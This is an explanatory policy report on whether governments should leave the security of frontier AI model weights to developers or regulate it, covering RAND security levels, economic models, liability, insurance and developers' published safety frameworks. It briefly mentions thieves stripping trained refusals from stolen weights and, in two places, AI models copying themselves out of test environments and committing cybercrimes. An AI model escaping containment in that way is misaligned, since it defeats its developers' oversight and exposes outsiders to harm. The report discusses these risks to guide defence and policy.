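# Self-regulation, co-regulation or mandatory regulation for the security of frontier AI systems and model weights

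## What has to be protected, and the four options

Frontier AI systems are the most capable artificial intelligence models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them at great expense. These developers hold files that criminals and foreign intelligence services want to copy. Security regulation covers the rules developers follow to prevent theft, the checks on whether they comply, and the consequences if they do not. A government has four broad options: it can leave security to the developers, publish a voluntary standard, share regulation with an industry body, or impose duties by law.

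### Model weights

The most valuable of these files contain a model's weights. A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and predicts what should come next, using a huge quantity of adjustable numbers. During training, the developer's computers run enormous amounts of text through the formula and change the numbers slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. The weights are the final values of these numbers. For a frontier model, they fill terabytes of storage.

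Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Both models are now old, but the gap between the two costs explains why weights are worth stealing. A thief who copies the weights benefits from the chips, data and research that went into training without paying for any of them. The thief still needs hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the formula), though the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

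Someone who steals a model's weights can get around the developer's safeguards. Some safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own servers, where it can watch for dangerous requests and close the accounts of abusers. These do not apply to a copy on somebody else's machines. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Thiergart, in the talk *Security* (2025), warned that a thief can remove these too, and that the developer then has no control over who uses the model or for what.

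Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. The thief has a copy of the file and can make more, and the developer cannot update or switch off copies on machines it does not control. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. A fine after the event can punish a careless developer and deter others, but it cannot get the weights back.

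Thieves also want the research methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of methods with the theft of weights. A stolen weight file gives the thief a working model at once. A stolen training method may be worth more in the long run, since it can improve every later model, but only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it. Methods are also much harder to guard, because an employee can memorize one or reveal it by accident in conversation, whereas a weight file of several terabytes can stay on a few closely monitored servers. That is a good reason for rules to start with weights.

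Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND's scheme excludes these models because guarding one copy would not stop people from getting another.

Evaluations need protection too. These are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and some test for dangerous skills such as hacking. If test questions leak, a developer can train a model to pass. Leaked results can show an attacker which models are worth stealing, and attackers can also break in through the accounts that outside testers use. The test environment must also keep the model being tested from getting out. Thiergart urges developers to treat AI models as a new type of insider threat and to build containment that stops a model from copying itself out.

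### Attackers and security levels

How much protection the weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and collected 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Many are ordinary hacking, such as cracking a password or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, compromising a supplier or picking up the signals a machine gives off. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, because a developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

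The experts scored how feasible each method is for five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). RAND then defined five security levels to match. Each security measure first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it defends against, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | One attacker it should hold off | Some of the measures it adds |
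|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A hobbyist hacker | Multifactor login; encryption of the weights as far as practical |
| SL2 | A professional hacker who makes a moderate effort against a target of opportunity | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | A disgruntled employee | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; two independent layers of security |
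| SL4 | A state-sponsored hacking group on a standard operation | Hardware limits on the rate of outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, for which these weights are a top priority | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use; eight independent layers |

The same state can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, but it puts more effort into an SL5 operation. The leading powers can run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, while SL5 covers the handful they care about most. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably beyond the three weaker classes of attacker but available to one or both of the stronger classes. A developer that plans only for criminals and insiders may never have considered these eight methods.

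The SL4 limit on outgoing data, for example, gives the security team more time to notice a theft. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out no more than one megabyte per second, a thief who has broken into the system would need about 23 days to copy them. The experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some called it extremely useful, while others said it was useless and would badly hamper legitimate work.

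Though their views on SL1 and SL2 largely converged, they also disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A rule that requires SL2 can therefore draw on broad professional agreement, unlike one that requires SL4.

No developer could have complied with a rule demanding SL5 in 2024, when RAND judged that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers. RAND thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, probably with help from national security agencies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still use the levels for weights and add a parallel set for research methods. However, the threat that each level is meant to stop can change. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*,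 Nevo, lead author on the 2024 work, expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more dangerous.

According to Thiergart, developers do not state their security level publicly, so outsiders can only estimate it. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were completing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well below that. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. If either estimate is right, a determined state could steal the weights.

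### The four elements of a security regime

RAND's security levels describe what it takes to stop a given attacker. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so somebody still has to decide which level a model needs, check whether the developer has reached it, and act if the developer has not.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how US security regimes handle these tasks in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. It finds the same four elements in every regime it studied.

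- Leadership and capacity: an organisation with the legal authority, expertise and staff to run the regime. The US health-privacy law HIPAA covers more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 its investigative staff shrank by 30 percent, at one point to 60 people, while complaints and incidents rose.
- Requirements: what firms must do to protect their systems, data and premises.
- Verification: the process that establishes whether they do it, from a signed statement by the firm itself to audits, inspections and automated scans. Some of the scanners that certify payment-card security missed known weaknesses, so that firms with serious holes passed.
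- Enforcement: what happens to a firm that falls short. It may have to carry out a correction plan, pay a fine, lose a licence or contract, or see its failure made public.

Mitch and colleagues conclude that when one of these elements is weak, fewer firms comply and security gaps become more frequent. They had too little public data on security performance to say which design produces the most secure firms. Their evidence is mostly about compliance, which is easier to observe than whether security measures prevent theft.

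### Types of requirement

A prescriptive requirement specifies the method. US rules for contractors that handle classified information, for instance, set out detailed procedures for protecting it. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that these rules were easier to follow because they were unambiguous. Critics usually complain that firms complete the checklist and then assume they are secure.

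An outcome-based requirement specifies the result and leaves the method to the firm. The US programme for high-risk chemical facilities had 18 such standards, with objectives like deterring theft and controlling access. This approach suits unusual sites, such as a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building and needs good locks there more than a fence around the campus. But somebody competent has to judge whether each firm's method is good enough, and two auditors may disagree.

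Risk-informed requirements depend on the level of risk. Under HIPAA, for example, health care providers assess their own risks and choose safeguards to match. Smaller providers reported trouble with the assessments because they lacked the expertise, and small AI developers might have the same problem.

A prescriptive rule for weights might require two people to approve every access. An outcome-based rule might require that no single employee be able to copy the weights, and let the developer choose how to ensure this. A risk-informed rule might require SL3 where a model could help someone build a biological weapon and SL2 where it could not. Many regimes combine these types. RAND's scale does too, because it defines each level by an outcome and then lists measures that are close to a prescription.

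### The four options

The options differ in who writes the standard, who checks, who punishes, and whether a developer may stay out.

| Option | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who punishes | May a developer stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Each developer, for itself | The developer, or auditors it chooses | No dedicated body; customers can leave and courts can apply general law | Yes, there is nothing to join |
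| Self-regulation to a government standard | Government writes or endorses it | Largely the developer, which vouches for itself | Customers and the courts, for example over false claims | Yes |
| Co-regulation | An industry body, or government with the industry body applying the rules | The industry body, under government supervision | The industry body, with powers from government, or government itself | No, if the rules cover it |
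| Mandatory regulation | The legislature or a public authority | A public authority, or auditors who answer to it | A public authority or the courts | No, if the law covers it |

A government can endorse a standard it did not draft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a non-profit project in which more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and security researchers, are working on a standard for SL5. Developers that adopted it today would still be acting under the status quo. If a government endorsed the same text, they would be following a government standard, and if a legislature wrote it into law, they would have to comply.

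Developers could set up an association, agree on a security standard and certify members that pass an outside audit. Mitch and colleagues sketch a scheme like this, in which the heaviest penalty is to lose the certificate and have the failure published. This is self-regulation by a group instead of by a single firm, and it belongs with the status quo. It resembles co-regulation because an industry body runs it, but that body has no powers from government and answers to no public supervisor, and a developer that dislikes the audit can leave.

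The US electricity industry shows how state backing can turn self-regulation into co-regulation. For years an industry group called NERC ran voluntary reliability and security standards for the power grid. Some companies did not fully comply, and NERC itself asked for legal powers. In 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history, Congress gave it the power to penalise companies that broke the rules. That made the arrangement co-regulation, even though the group and the industry were the same as before.

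A law that requires each developer to write a security plan and follow it is hard to classify for a different reason. It is mandatory in form, because the developers it covers can't opt out and an authority can punish those that break their plans, but its content is self-regulation, because each developer decides how much its plan demands. Developers would soon learn to promise less, because the authority could punish one that promised SL4 and reached SL3 but not one that promised SL2 and reached it, even though the first developer's weights would be safer.

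Letting firms write their own security plans is acceptable if somebody else can reject a weak one. High-risk chemical facilities in the United States wrote their own plans, but they had to meet 18 government standards, and officials reviewed the plans for adequacy. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce it. A good law of this type holds developers to a minimum they did not set and lets an authority send their plans back.

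Jurisdictions mix these options. The United States licenses nuclear plants through a federal regulator, oversees the power grid jointly with NERC, and has left payment-card security to an industry council. A single regime can also mix them. HIPAA's duties are binding, but in its early years the health department relied mainly on organisations to assess their own compliance. Government purchasing is another variant, which Mitch and colleagues include among their own four models for AI. Under it, a developer must meet security conditions only if it wants to sell to federal agencies. One developer could face binding conditions on its government contracts, a voluntary standard for its other business, and nothing but its own policy for a model it uses only in-house.

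## How much security a developer buys on its own

Developers have reasons to protect their weights even if no government tells them to. Each of the four options changes or adds to those reasons. To choose among the options, a government needs a rough idea of how much security developers would buy anyway and how far that falls short of what everyone else would want.

### Incentives for and against security

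The weights are a trade secret, and a competitor that obtained them could sell a similar service. A publicly known theft would also drive away customers, especially businesses that send the developer confidential data, and people harmed with the stolen model might sue. Mitch and colleagues point out that firms can also justify spending on security when it makes them eligible for government contracts. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that AI developers can hardly do business with large companies unless they carry general liability and cyber insurance.

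But security is expensive and slows developers down. Researchers who need a colleague's approval whenever they touch the weights run fewer experiments, and a developer that delays a release until its defences are ready gives its rivals a head start. Mitch and colleagues warn that developers in a race may see security as a constraint and skimp on it. In a review of the economic literature, Trout adds that competition can discourage safety investments that firms must pay for upfront. Much of the cost of a secure data centre is fixed, so a developer with many rivals has less revenue to cover it. Managers also tend to stay in a post for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, while a serious theft may not happen during their tenure.

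Customers can't see most of the security they would be paying for. They can test whether a model writes good code, but not whether a technician at the data centre would take a bribe. If one developer has reached SL2 and another SL4, their products look the same, and the second has to charge more or earn less. Trout reports that in economic models, firms generally take less care when buyers can see less of a product's safety. A firm's reputation can partly make up for this, but less so as competition increases. Reputation is also a poor guide to the security of weights, because thefts are rare and skilled thieves leave no trace, so a developer with weak defences may go for years without a known incident.

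Finally, much of the harm from a theft may fall on people who never dealt with the developer. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt strangers. Customers can refuse to buy a dangerous product, which gives the firm some reason to take care even without lawsuits, but strangers can't put that pressure on the firm. For example, if a criminal group uses stolen weights to attack a hospital, the hospital may never have bought anything from the developer.

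### The case for relying on self-interest

Even so, there is a serious argument for leaving developers alone. Losing the asset that outsiders want protected would hurt the developer more than losing any other. Frontier developers have money and skilled engineers, they know their own systems better than any inspector could, and several have voluntarily published security policies. Mitch and colleagues make much of this case and also describe the drawbacks of strict rules, which could shut out small firms and slow research. Foreign competitors may not face similar rules.

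The fear of bankruptcy can give a firm further reason to take care. Trout describes a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm's owners stand to lose its future profits as well as its present assets. A firm that mainly fears being bankrupted by damages from an accident may take more care than society would want, while one that mainly fears being bankrupted by poor profits takes too little. An AI startup that must keep up with its rivals or run out of funding looks more like the second kind of firm.

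The argument from self-interest is weakest when the thief is a foreign state. An intelligence service that copies a model for its own use might never sell a competing product. The developer would then lose few customers and might not find out about the theft. The harm would fall mostly on other people. Protecting against a state also costs much more than protecting against criminals, and money may not be enough without the government help that RAND expects SL5 to require.

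Other dangerous industries have faced the same mismatch between who pays for security and who benefits. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility, according to Mitch and colleagues, and an attack on one could harm the neighbours far more than the owner. The founders of the security regimes they studied generally believed that market forces were too weak to produce adequate safeguards. That belief is some evidence about those industries, but there is less evidence about AI. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there is little precedent for a security lapse at an AI company causing great harm to society. The size of the external harm therefore has to be forecast, and people whose forecasts differ will disagree about regulation.

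### The Gordon-Loeb model

A simple economic model shows how much depends on that forecast. Gordon and Loeb introduced the model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) to work out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information.

The model starts with the probability *v* that a breach will happen if the firm spends nothing extra, and the loss *L* that the firm would suffer. Multiplying them gives the expected loss, *vL*. The firm then chooses its security spending, *z*, which lowers the probability of a breach to *S(z)*. Each additional dollar lowers it by less than the one before, because a sensible firm fixes the cheapest and most serious weaknesses first. The firm wants to minimise the sum of what it spends and what it still expects to lose:

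*z + S(z)L*

A developer should keep spending on security as long as another dollar cuts its expected loss by more than a dollar. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) illustrates this with a fictional household appliance maker that sorts its databases into 20 groups by value and vulnerability. For each group, the company asks whether another $1 million of security would cut its expected loss by at least $1 million. No group gets more than $4 million, even though a breach of the most valuable ones would cost $100 million.

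That result follows a general pattern. For two broad classes of *S(z)*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is never more than about 37 percent (1/*e*) of the expected loss, and it is often much less. Other mathematicians extended the result to many more functions, but *Investing in Cybersecurity* also cites cases where it fails because the function breaks their assumptions. Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm shouldn't always spend the most on its most vulnerable information, because that information may be too expensive to defend.

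The evidence for the model is modest. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), part of Gordon and Loeb's own university, says the model has been tested and "at least partially confirmed" in several settings. Nobody has estimated *S(z)* for the theft of frontier model weights, which would require data on many developers' spending and losses.

### The example developer

An invented company, the example developer, can show how the calculation works. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year. With no extra spending, it has a 30 percent chance each year of losing its weights, so *v* = 0.3. A theft would cost the developer itself 5,000 and society as a whole 50,000, including the developer's own loss. The external harm is the difference, 45,000. Spending lowers the probability of theft according to

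*S(z) = v / (1 + az)*, with *a* = 0.01.

The number *a* measures how productive security spending is. When *a* is 0.01, the first 100 of spending halves the probability of theft, from 30 to 15 percent. The next 100 cuts it only to 10 percent.

To find the best amount, set the saving from one more unit of spending equal to its cost:

*avL / (1 + az)² = 1*, and therefore *z = (√(avL) − 1) / a*.

For the developer, *avL* is 0.01 × 0.3 × 5,000 = 15. The square root of 15 is about 3.87, so the developer's best spending is about 287, which leaves a 7.7 percent yearly risk of theft. For society, *L* is 50,000 and *avL* is 150. The square root of 150 is about 12.25, so the best spending is about 1,125, which leaves a yearly risk of 2.4 percent.

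| Yearly spending | Yearly risk of theft | Developer's expected loss | What one more unit saves the developer | What one more unit saves society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1,500 | 15 | 150 |
| 100 | 15% | 750 | 3.75 | 37.5 |
| 287 | 7.7% | 387 | 1 | 10 |
| 600 | 4.3% | 214 | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| 1,125 | 2.4% | 122 | 0.1 | 1 |

The developer spends $287 million a year on security, which removes about three quarters of the risk. It stops there even though another $1 million would save society about $10 million, because nine tenths of that saving would go to other people.

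Raising security spending from 287 to 1,125 a year would cost the developer an extra 837. Its own expected losses would fall by 265, leaving a net cost of about 573. Everybody else's expected losses would fall by about 2,383, so society would gain overall, but the developer would have no financial reason to spend more. To change its decision, a government would have to make the lower level of spending at least 573 a year more expensive, or pay the developer a comparable amount to spend more.

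These results depend on invented inputs, and the external harm is the most disputed of them. The first three rows of the next table differ only in that harm. In the last row, security spending is ten times less productive (*a* = 0.001), as it might be against a very capable state.

| Assumption | Developer spends | Risk it leaves | Society would want | Risk left then | Developer's net cost of moving |
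|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External harm of 45,000 | 287 | 7.7% | 1,125 | 2.4% | 573 |
| External harm of 5,000 | 287 | 7.7% | 448 | 5.5% | 47 |
| External harm of 500 | 287 | 7.7% | 306 | 7.4% | Less than 1 |
| External harm of 45,000, less productive spending | 225 | 24.5% | 2,873 | 7.7% | 1,811 |

If a theft harms outsiders only a tenth as much as it harms the developer, the developer will choose almost as much security as is best for society. A security law would then achieve very little, and its administrative costs could easily exceed the benefit. Someone who expects stolen models to do little damage to outsiders can accept the calculation and still prefer the status quo.

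The last row is worrying because the developer spends less than before against a stronger attacker, since each million buys so little protection. It accepts a risk of almost one in four, while society would want it to spend more than twelve times as much. If *a* fell below about 0.0007, making security even less productive, the developer would do best to spend nothing extra.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* describes how Gordon and colleagues extended the original model to external harm in this way, by adding other people's losses to *L*. The ceiling of 37 percent then applies to society's expected loss. For the example developer, the best level of spending for society is 1,125 a year. That is 7.5 percent of society's expected loss of 15,000 but three quarters of the developer's own expected loss of 1,500, so a developer that considered only its own losses would find the amount far too high.

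Two of the model's simplifications matter for weights. The model treats the probability of an attack as fixed, but a real attacker can study the defences and try harder. In economists' later models, where the attacker reacts, a firm's best spending can be much higher, so the example may understate what a prudent developer would spend. The model also assumes that enough money can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero. Some of the experts RAND interviewed would reject this for the most capable states. If they are right, 2,873 a year might not buy the protection shown in the last row.

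### When a rival's security matters

Unlike the developer in the example, real developers watch each other when making this choice. Mitch and colleagues suggest that a developer may put off spending on security if it thinks its peers are skimping. A game with two developers shows why. Each decides whether to secure its weights or skimp. The payoffs below measure how good each outcome is for one of them and are unrelated to the dollar amounts above.

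| The developer's choice | If the rival secures | If the rival skimps |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 6 | 2 |
| Skimp | 8 or 5 | 4 |

Both developers are better off if both secure their weights than if neither does, partly because they share a reputation. Trout compares the danger to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and argues that a similar disaster in AI could devastate the whole industry. A developer that secures its weights alone gets a payoff of only 2, because it pays for security and falls behind its rival, whose weights remain easy to steal. The outcome depends on how much a developer gains by skimping on security while its rival does not.

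Suppose a developer gains 8 by skimping on security while its rival secures. Skimping is then the better choice whatever the rival does: the developer gets 8 instead of 6 if the rival secures, and 4 instead of 2 if the rival skimps. Both developers skimp and end up with 4, though both would prefer 6. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The developers could promise each other to do better, but each would gain by breaking the promise even if it were certain that the other would keep it. Only an average penalty of more than 2 for skimping would make securing the better choice. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the penalty for those they catch must exceed 8.

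A rival can sometimes impose the penalty itself. If the two developers face the same choice every year, one can threaten to permanently stop investing in security if the other skimps. Skimping then gains a developer 2 in the first year but loses it 2 in every later year. A developer will keep its promise if it values each year at least half as much as the year before. But this works only if the rival notices the skimping, and a developer that expects to win the race within a year has little reason to fear retaliation.

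Now suppose that skimping alone yields only 5. A developer that expects its rival to secure will secure too, because 6 is more than 5. One that expects its rival to skimp will skimp, because 4 is more than 2. Either outcome can last, and which one the developers reach depends on how much they trust each other. With these payoffs, a developer should secure if it believes there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will. Credible assurance that both are secure is enough, without any fine. A small penalty would still help, since deducting 1 from the payoff for skimping would lower that threshold to one-third.

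The two versions call for different policies. In the second, a shared standard and reliable checks could be enough, even if nobody could punish violations. In the first, the same standard would fail, because a developer that learned its rivals were secure would see a chance to get ahead of them.

As long as nobody can check who keeps their pledges, broken pledges aren't evidence for either version of the game, because a developer that doubts its rival will skimp on security in both. Developers that know their rivals are secure would provide better evidence. The second version fits if they match those rivals, and the first fits if they cut back. Sales figures could show how many customers move to whichever developer releases first, and whether they come back. Internal budgets and release plans could show how long security work delays a model, and how much the developer thinks it would lose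 from a delay.

There is little evidence so far. Mitch and colleagues argue that common requirements can make security less of a competitive disadvantage if firms trust that their peers face the same standards. Their argument sounds like the second version. But they interviewed only 17 people about AI security, few of whom worked at AI developers at the time. They also didn't measure what a developer gains by skimping on security. The American power companies that fell short of NERC's voluntary rules fit the first version better, although a company that lacked money or skill would also have fallen short.

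### Whether customers pay for safety

If customers paid developers enough for safety, the gap in the example would be smaller. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this with a model of one AI developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost.

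In Tsoy's model, the developer first decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting more training data. It then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms make their own safety investments to adapt the AI model to their needs, and finally compete for customers. Both kinds of investment reduce the cost of errors, with diminishing returns. Tsoy's formula for this cost is mathematically identical to one that Gordon and Loeb used for breaches.

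Competition among the travel agencies generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits. An agency that makes fewer expensive mistakes takes business from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. The AI developer may invest too little, because its work makes the model safer for every agency but it recovers only part of the benefit through the prices it negotiates. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the developer to do more, but they negotiate separately, so this doesn't happen.

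Tsoy also tests some remedies. A minimum level of safety, whether for the developer's model or the finished product, never reduces investment in the model, though a very strict one can drive the developer out of the market or deter the agencies from using AI. Weak regulation could backfire, however, in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which Tsoy discusses. Larger fines for accidents raise investment but reduce profits. Subsidies raise both, at the taxpayer's expense.

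None of this is direct evidence about stolen weights. Tsoy considers frequent, minor errors and excludes catastrophes. The model has a single developer, identical customer firms and perfect enforcement, and its main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Still, in Tsoy's model the developer may invest too little in safety even though the firms that suffer from an unsafe system negotiate with it directly. The future victims of stolen weights don't negotiate with anyone, so there is even less reason to expect the market to pay for their protection.

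### Liability

Courts could close the gap by making a developer pay for the harm it does to outsiders. In the example, if the developer expected to pay for every loss, *L* would rise from 5,000 to 50,000, and the developer would choose to spend 1,125 without any security standard. A court would not have to know how to protect weights, because the developer would work that out.

In practice, victims would have to trace their losses to a particular stolen model, and the thief has good reason to hide the connection. They might also have to prove that the developer was careless. A developer that expects to pay only some of the time will give the threat of liability less weight.

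A developer may also be what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning that its assets could not cover the damages it might owe. If the example developer would go bankrupt after losing 20,000, it has no financial reason to care about losses beyond that. It would spend about 675 and leave a 3.9 percent risk. That is better than spending 287 and leaving a 7.7 percent risk, but still well short of what society would want. Trout cites strong evidence that firms behave this way when they face liability for environmental damage.

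How many frontier developers are in this position depends on the size of the disaster. Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily absorb a sudden bill of $20 billion. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money if their investors stayed confident. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have since grown several times over, so a bill of that size is less likely to ruin them now, though a larger one still could.

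### Insurance

Insurers have a financial interest in preventing the losses they cover. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) quotes the US Department of Homeland Security as hoping that insurers would reward firms for better protection with lower premiums and more coverage.

Insurance can also make firms less careful. Suppose the example developer buys a policy that covers 4,000 of its own 5,000 loss, at a fixed premium that doesn't depend on its security. With only 1,000 at stake, its best spending falls from 287 to about 73, and the risk of theft rises to 17 percent. Economists call this moral hazard. If the insurer could measure the developer's security perfectly and adjust the premium to match, the developer would go back to spending 287. It would spend more than that only if the policy covered harm to outsiders for which the developer was legally liable, or if the insurer did more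 than set a price.

Trout, who works at an AI insurance company but did not receive funding from it for this research, asks when insurers reduce harm overall, even though being insured can make firms less careful (moral hazard). Insurers can inspect a firm, make coverage conditional on precautions, refuse to insure it, or pay for safety research. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. But insurers often fail to cooperate in this way, and some have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance.

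Trout concludes that insurers could help most with rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. Neither customers nor courts give firms enough reason to prevent these, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident about them. Insurers are used to planning for rare disasters. European rules, for instance, require them to hold enough capital to survive a year of reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence.

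Insurers are least willing to cover these losses. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. Commercial insurers also seem unable to cover a single company for more than about $20 billion, less than half the loss in the example. Trout therefore proposes that governments require the major AI developers to insure against a narrow set of catastrophes. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover all the developers. The law would forbid a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer it alone owned.

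Even this plan suits accidents better than theft. Trout excludes deliberate attacks and misuse because the people who commit them can't insure themselves against the consequences. One example of an insurable catastrophe in the analysis is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes, so a policy might give developers a reason to contain models better during testing. A theft made possible by a developer's carelessness is also partly an accident, and an insurer could cover that carelessness. But if the thief was a foreign state, the insurer might call the theft a warlike act and refuse to pay.

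Insurers would also have to judge how attackers respond to security measures. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* uses a model in which attackers react to the security investments of groups of firms. A criminal who finds one developer well defended may try another, so a precaution that lowers the first developer's premium may do little to improve security across the industry. A state that wants a particular model is more likely to keep trying, and an insurer with few past cases would struggle to price that risk.

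## Judging the status quo

Under the status quo, developers write their own security rules and decide for themselves whether they have followed them. A government can judge how well this works by looking at what developers have promised, what they have done, and how much outsiders can find out.

### What developers have promised

Most large developers have published a frontier safety framework, in which they list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and state what they will do when a model acquires one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve published frameworks. Eleven cover the protection of weights, nine give conditions for halting a release,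 and eight give conditions for halting development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

The table compares six developers. The entries for Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI are as of December 2025. "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for its package of protections.

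| Developer | Level aimed at | Trigger | Wording that allows exit | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | ASL-3; roughly SL4 only as a recommendation to the whole industry | ASL-3: help with known chemical or biological weapons. SL4: novel weapons, or automated AI research | It "cannot commit" to the industry recommendations unilaterally | Yearly review of procedures; review of risk reports in narrow cases |
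| OpenAI (April 2025 and May 2026) | No RAND level; a list of controls | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Safeguards may drop if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Standard commercial security audits |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | SL2+, SL3 or SL4 | SL2+: weapons, hacking or manipulation. SL3: faster AI research. SL4: fully automated AI research | It may judge a lower level adequate, for example if rivals do no better | Outside parties "where appropriate" |
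| Meta | No RAND level; access limited to a small group | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack | Protection only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | General intentions |
| xAI | Enough to stop a motivated thief who is not a state | Scores on benchmarks for misuse and loss of control | Describes measures that xAI "may utilize" | General intentions |
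| Zhipu AI | No published framework, although it signed up at Seoul | None | None needed | None |

Zhipu also releases many of its models' weights for download, so for those models theft is not the issue.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most specific of these documents, because it recommends a RAND level for each of its critical capabilities. It also adds its own level, SL2+, which combines SL2 with measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, such as background checks and simulated attacks. The framework recommends only SL2+ for a model that could help with biological weapons, because the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be skilled enough at hacking to steal it. This reasoning overlooks the possibility that a more skilled thief could sell or publish the weights. For a model that greatly helps hackers, the framework accepts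 that well-resourced states might want it, but argues that defenders could adapt and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists controls, including encryption, detailed logs and approval by several people for access to weights, but its chapter on security doesn't set a RAND level. That makes OpenAI's commitment hard to break, since the same controls could be part of a weak system or a strong one. OpenAI also pays for two common outside assessments, neither of which tests whether it could keep out a foreign intelligence service. A SOC 2 Type II audit checks whether the controls a company describes worked over a period of months, and ISO 27001 certification confirms that the company manages information security systematically.

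### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) shows how much a voluntary promise can change. Anthropic described the 2025 version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its protections fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund describe the other changes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

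Anthropic weakened its security commitments for future models but kept those for existing models. It still promises unconditionally to maintain its ASL-3 protections. The old policy also promised a higher "ASL-4" standard, intended to stop states from stealing weights, though Anthropic never clearly defined it. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with a recommendation that the whole industry adopt protection of that strength. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, keeps this arrangement.

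Anthropic's old promise was always weaker than it looked. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic relax its protections only in an "extreme emergency". The second also allowed it when a rival was about to reach the same capability without equivalent protections. Under both versions, Anthropic would have started with strong security and lowered it if others did less. Now it starts from a lower level and will raise it only if its competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

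Anthropic argues that if one developer stops to improve its security while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. This resembles the game between two developers in the previous section. Anthropic therefore promises to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models have contained the risk of catastrophe. A developer in the second version of the game, where trust is enough, would make this promise and keep it. But developers cannot see each other's defences, so Anthropic may never get that evidence. Until it does, the promise requires nothing of Anthropic, and a developer that planned to skimp on security could make it too.

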